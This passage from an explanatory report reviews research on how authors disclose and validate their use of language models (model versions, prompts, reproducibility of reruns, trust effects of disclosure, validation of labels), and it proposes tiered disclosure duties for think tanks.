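The gap is widest for the model version. Korn and colleagues counted only specific releases as versions, so "gpt-3.5" didn't qualify. They suggest that some authors don't know a company can update a model without renaming it, and that others think the difference is negligible. Page limits may also lead authors to cut details. About a third of reviewers don't consider the exact prompt essential, so an author who omits it may not be asked to add it.

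Even careful authors can miss a detail. Korn and colleagues used three models to screen papers, and they report each model's dated version, the temperature, the full prompt and the accuracy compared with manual screening. But they also credit "Gemini-2.5 and ChatGPT" in their acknowledgements with supporting data extraction, without giving exact versions.

Most of these papers test tools built on a model, such as a program that repairs faulty code, whereas a policy analyst uses a model to learn about something else. The exact model version matters in both cases. Software engineers probably know more about version numbers than policy analysts do, so policy reports are unlikely to give them more often. The figures may be somewhat out of date, since many of the papers probably date from mid-2024 or earlier.

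### Declared and undeclared use

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) compares how much AI writing help authors declared with how much statistical methods detected. About 70 per cent of the 5,114 journals studied had an AI policy, and almost all of those policies required disclosure. Yet only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 (0.1 per cent) declared such help. The rate had risen to 0.43 per cent by early 2025, but He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that declared it.

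Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since about 70 per cent of all the journals had one, the policies don't seem to have made authors much more likely to disclose.

The ratio of 40 to one doesn't measure rule-breaking. The method estimates AI use across large groups of papers, so it can't identify which papers used it, and it may count formulaic or non-native English as AI writing. It also can't distinguish polishing, which some policies exempt, from drafting. He and Bu looked for declarations only in methods sections and acknowledgements, so they would have missed any in a cover letter. The study covers only writing, so it can't detect undeclared use of AI for labelling.

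Authors seem to disclose more often when a conference asks them directly. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64 per cent of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40 per cent of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. ICLR encouraged authors to describe their AI use in a separate section, while EMNLP let them disclose it in a submission checklist. Researchers in these fields may be unusually willing to admit that they use AI.

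Most of the statements concerned uses that have little bearing on the findings. At ICLR, 96.5 per cent mentioned editing the paper and 2.1 per cent mentioned generating synthetic data. Yet when Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists which of 21 uses most needed disclosure, synthetic data came first. Generating data may be rarer than editing, and the statements can't show how many authors did it without disclosing it.

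One disclosure statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and the repetition wasn't due to shared authors. It described the model's role as polishing the text and said the authors took full responsibility. The statement may have been true of all 95 papers, but readers have little reason to rely on a paragraph that so many authors apparently copied.

### Attempts to rerun published studies

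Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tested whether outsiders could repeat studies from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 85 papers they reviewed, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, and the researchers could get only five to run. They ran each up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and reproduced two in part and none in full.

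Angermeir and colleagues could not test the other 64 studies, so those findings may still be correct. Even a failed rerun can be hard to interpret. One paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 per cent of Python programs into other programming languages, but the average across 15 reruns was about 52 per cent. The paper did not say which dated version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. The original figure may have been wrong, or the reruns may have used a different release.

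A successful rerun can also be weak evidence if the results vary a lot. In one study of security flaw detection, two-thirds of the original figures fell within the range of the reruns. But for one prompt, the share of flagged programs that actually had a flaw ranged from 50 to 82 per cent across 30 runs, so any original figure in that range would have passed.

Most of the obstacles, such as missing scripts, unspecified versions of software libraries and programming errors, had little to do with language models. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that companies had withdrawn some of them, which affected at least four of the 18 studies. Policy researchers who share code are likely to have the same problems, although a script that labels documents is usually simpler than a software engineering tool.

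Official approval of the materials was not a reliable guide either. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, awards a badge to papers whose code and data reviewers judge complete and reusable. About a year after the conferences, half of the papers with this badge did not meet its requirements, and may never have met them. A think tank that creates a similar badge should therefore have someone outside the project run the code before awarding the badge.

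Economics offers little evidence so far. Vilhuber said in December 2024 that almost none of his 1,700 replication packages used a language model. His team now handles about 400 articles a year, according to the AEA Data Editor website. At that rate, about half of the 1,700 would have arrived before 2023, when few economists had used a language model in their research. Some later packages may contain downloaded exposure scores but no code that calls a model.

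The remark is now out of date. *Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026), which Vilhuber co-wrote, reports that researchers increasingly use language models to generate data. Nobody has yet published a large test of whether outsiders can rerun the analyses in the resulting economics papers.

### Why authors stay silent

Many authors may not know what they have to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had disclosure policies. Most of these policies borrowed from four professional societies, none of which specified what details a statement should contain. Exemptions can also confuse authors, and a critic quoted by Bradford in *The Scientist* wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends.

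Disclosure also takes effort. Naming a model is easy, but preparing code that a stranger can run may take days, and an author gets little credit for it. A think tank analyst has even less incentive if no editor will ask for the files.

Confidential data rarely prevents authors from publishing their prompts. One exception is a prompt that includes real replies as labelled examples. The author can publish it without those examples and explain the omission, but outsiders then can't repeat the run exactly.

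Authors may also fear that readers will think less of their work if they disclose model use. He and Bu suggest this as one explanation for the low disclosure rate, though their study didn't ask authors about their motives. Times Higher Education put the explanation in its headline, *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). Experiments on trust suggest the fear is reasonable.

### What disclosure does to trust

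*The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on how people judge someone who discloses using AI for tasks ranging from communication and analysis to art. In the grading experiment, as Glessmer (2025) describes it, a professor disclosed using AI, disclosed using a human teaching assistant, or made no statement. This design helps separate the effect of disclosing AI use from that of disclosing any help.

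Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports more than 5,000 participants in total and gives three of the results. Trust fell by 16 per cent among students whose professor used AI for grading, by 18 per cent among investors when a firm's adverts disclosed AI use, and by 20 per cent among clients of graphic designers. Softer wording, such as a statement that a person had reviewed the output, did not prevent the fall.

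Schilke and Reimann explain the fall in trust by legitimacy, meaning whether people see the behaviour as proper. A later study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, found that people who learned of AI use saw the work as less typical, less committed and less authentic. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, and it occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

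Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use. But an author may still gain by staying silent if exposure is unlikely. Suppose that disclosure would lower trust by 18 per cent and exposure by 30 per cent. An author who cared only about trust would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above 60 per cent. The chance of exposure is probably much lower than that for a model's labels in a spreadsheet.

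Other experiments found smaller or different effects:

- Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with technical backgrounds to rate research abstracts. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in abstracts that a model had edited averaged 0.83 when readers knew this and 0.28 when they had to guess.
- *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested 40 news readers. Detailed disclosures lowered trust but one-line disclosures did not. Both led readers to check sources more often.
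- In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), disclosure changed how authors edited abstracts but had no systematic effect on whether reviewers accepted them.

The first result is weaker than it looks. Trust in abstracts written entirely by a model was almost the same with disclosure (0.54) as without it (0.51). Trust in human-written abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.78 when readers learned that a person had written them. The comparison group also had to guess how much a model had contributed, which may have made them suspicious of every abstract. Schilke and Reimann compared people who disclosed with people who made no statement, which is closer to the choice an author faces.

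None of these experiments tested readers of a policy report with a methods annex. They measured trust in the work or its author, and lower trust is not always bad. If a model mislabelled a fifth of the council's replies, readers should trust the count less once they know. A more useful experiment would give some readers a good error rate and others a poor one, then test whether their trust changed accordingly. Since people who think AI is accurate react less strongly, publishing a good error rate might reduce the loss of trust, but this is untested.

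### A fully disclosed mistake

Suppose the council's analyst publishes everything, including a prompt that asks whether each writer "wants safer streets". The model labels 80 of the 100 replies "yes" in every run, and the analyst reports that 80 per cent of the writers support the 20 mph limit. Anyone can repeat the result, but it doesn't measure support for the limit, because many people who want safer streets would prefer a new crossing. A careful reader can notice the mistake from the published prompt, but the reported figure is still wrong.

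Comparing the labels with gold labels might not reveal this mistake either, because two colleagues who answered the same question about safer streets would agree with the model. The analyst needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether the people counted as supporters later signed a petition for the limit. Desai and colleagues found that such evidence is uncommon in leading social science journals. Of the 42 tasks for which authors reported any validation, 28 had only one kind, most often a comparison with another measure of the same concept.

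Some of those comparisons were also weak. For six tasks, the authors didn't report how well their human coders agreed with one another. Sometimes the human labels covered only a tiny part of the data, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. If 2 per cent of posts belonged to a category, a random sample of 50 would miss that category more than a third of the time. An author could then truthfully describe the model's labels as "validated" without having tested the model on that category.

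These findings strongly support requiring validation as well as disclosure. Readers can't work out a model's error rate from its name and prompt, and few will label documents themselves to measure it. The author already has the documents and can measure it once for everyone. A rule could also help change what researchers consider normal. In a review of 93 papers for *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues found that a large share recommended using models to label data without rigorous validation.

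There are also reasonable objections to requiring expert labels, which are expensive and contain mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used test datasets in which at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average. For some questions, such as how exposed a job is to AI, there may be no correct label to compare with. When gold labels are unavailable, a rule should therefore require authors to explain why and offer other evidence, such as results from several models.

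### Asking more when more depends on the model

Requiring the same disclosure for every use has drawbacks. An author who admits to using a model for proofreading may lose trust over something that can't affect the findings. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that disclosing help with translation can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker, which may bias reviewers. If nearly every paper includes a statement about polishing, readers may stop reading the statements and miss the few that matter.

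Mohapatra and Pruthi propose three levels of disclosure, based on how necessary their survey respondents considered it on a scale from 1 to 5. Disclosure would be required for uses that score at least 3.5, recommended for those from 2.5 to 3.5, and optional for the rest. Only three uses reach the top level: generating synthetic data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses. Thematic analysis of text, the closest match to the council's count, scores only slightly above 3. A think tank that adopted these levels could publish a headline figure based on a model's labels without having to mention the model.

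The survey also included questions about how closely people supervised the model. Low involvement raised the scores by about half a point on average, which would probably move thematic analysis into the top level. Still, a survey of what readers expect is a poor basis for rules about evidence. Fewer than half of the respondents wanted a disclosure to name the model, while almost all of Korn and colleagues' reviewers considered the name essential. Those reviewers were judging papers in which the model was central to the research, which probably explains much of the difference.

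One of those reviewers suggested a better principle, which was that authors must disclose the prompt if it is "core to the experiment". A think tank could apply this by asking what would happen to the conclusion if the model's output were wrong. The duties might then look like this:

| What the model did | If its output is wrong | What to disclose | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected grammar | The findings stand | Nothing, or a general statement | Meaning and references after the edit |
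| Suggested studies that the author then read | The author may have missed some | A sentence on how the search worked | Each source, plus a search without the model |
| Chose which documents to analyse | The sample may be biased | Model version, prompt and number excluded | A random sample of excluded documents |
| Produced a figure or label that supports a finding | The finding may be wrong | The full record | Errors in each group, with a corrected estimate |

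The effect of filtering, the third row, is easy to underestimate. In the study of party manifestos, GPT-4o kept far fewer sentences than the other two models did. Desai and colleagues found one filtering task with no reported validation. But in the 27 papers they examined, the labels most often fed directly into the main analysis, so the strictest duties would apply to much of this research.

The wording of a claim also affects how much checking it needs. If the council writes that most respondents support the limit, based on a count of 60 out of 100, the claim is false only if the count is too high by at least ten. If it writes that 60 per cent support the limit, an error of two or three matters. With a count of 52, overcounting by two would make even "most" false. An analyst with time for only a rough check could therefore make the weaker claim when the margin is wide, but should label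 more replies by hand when it is narrow.
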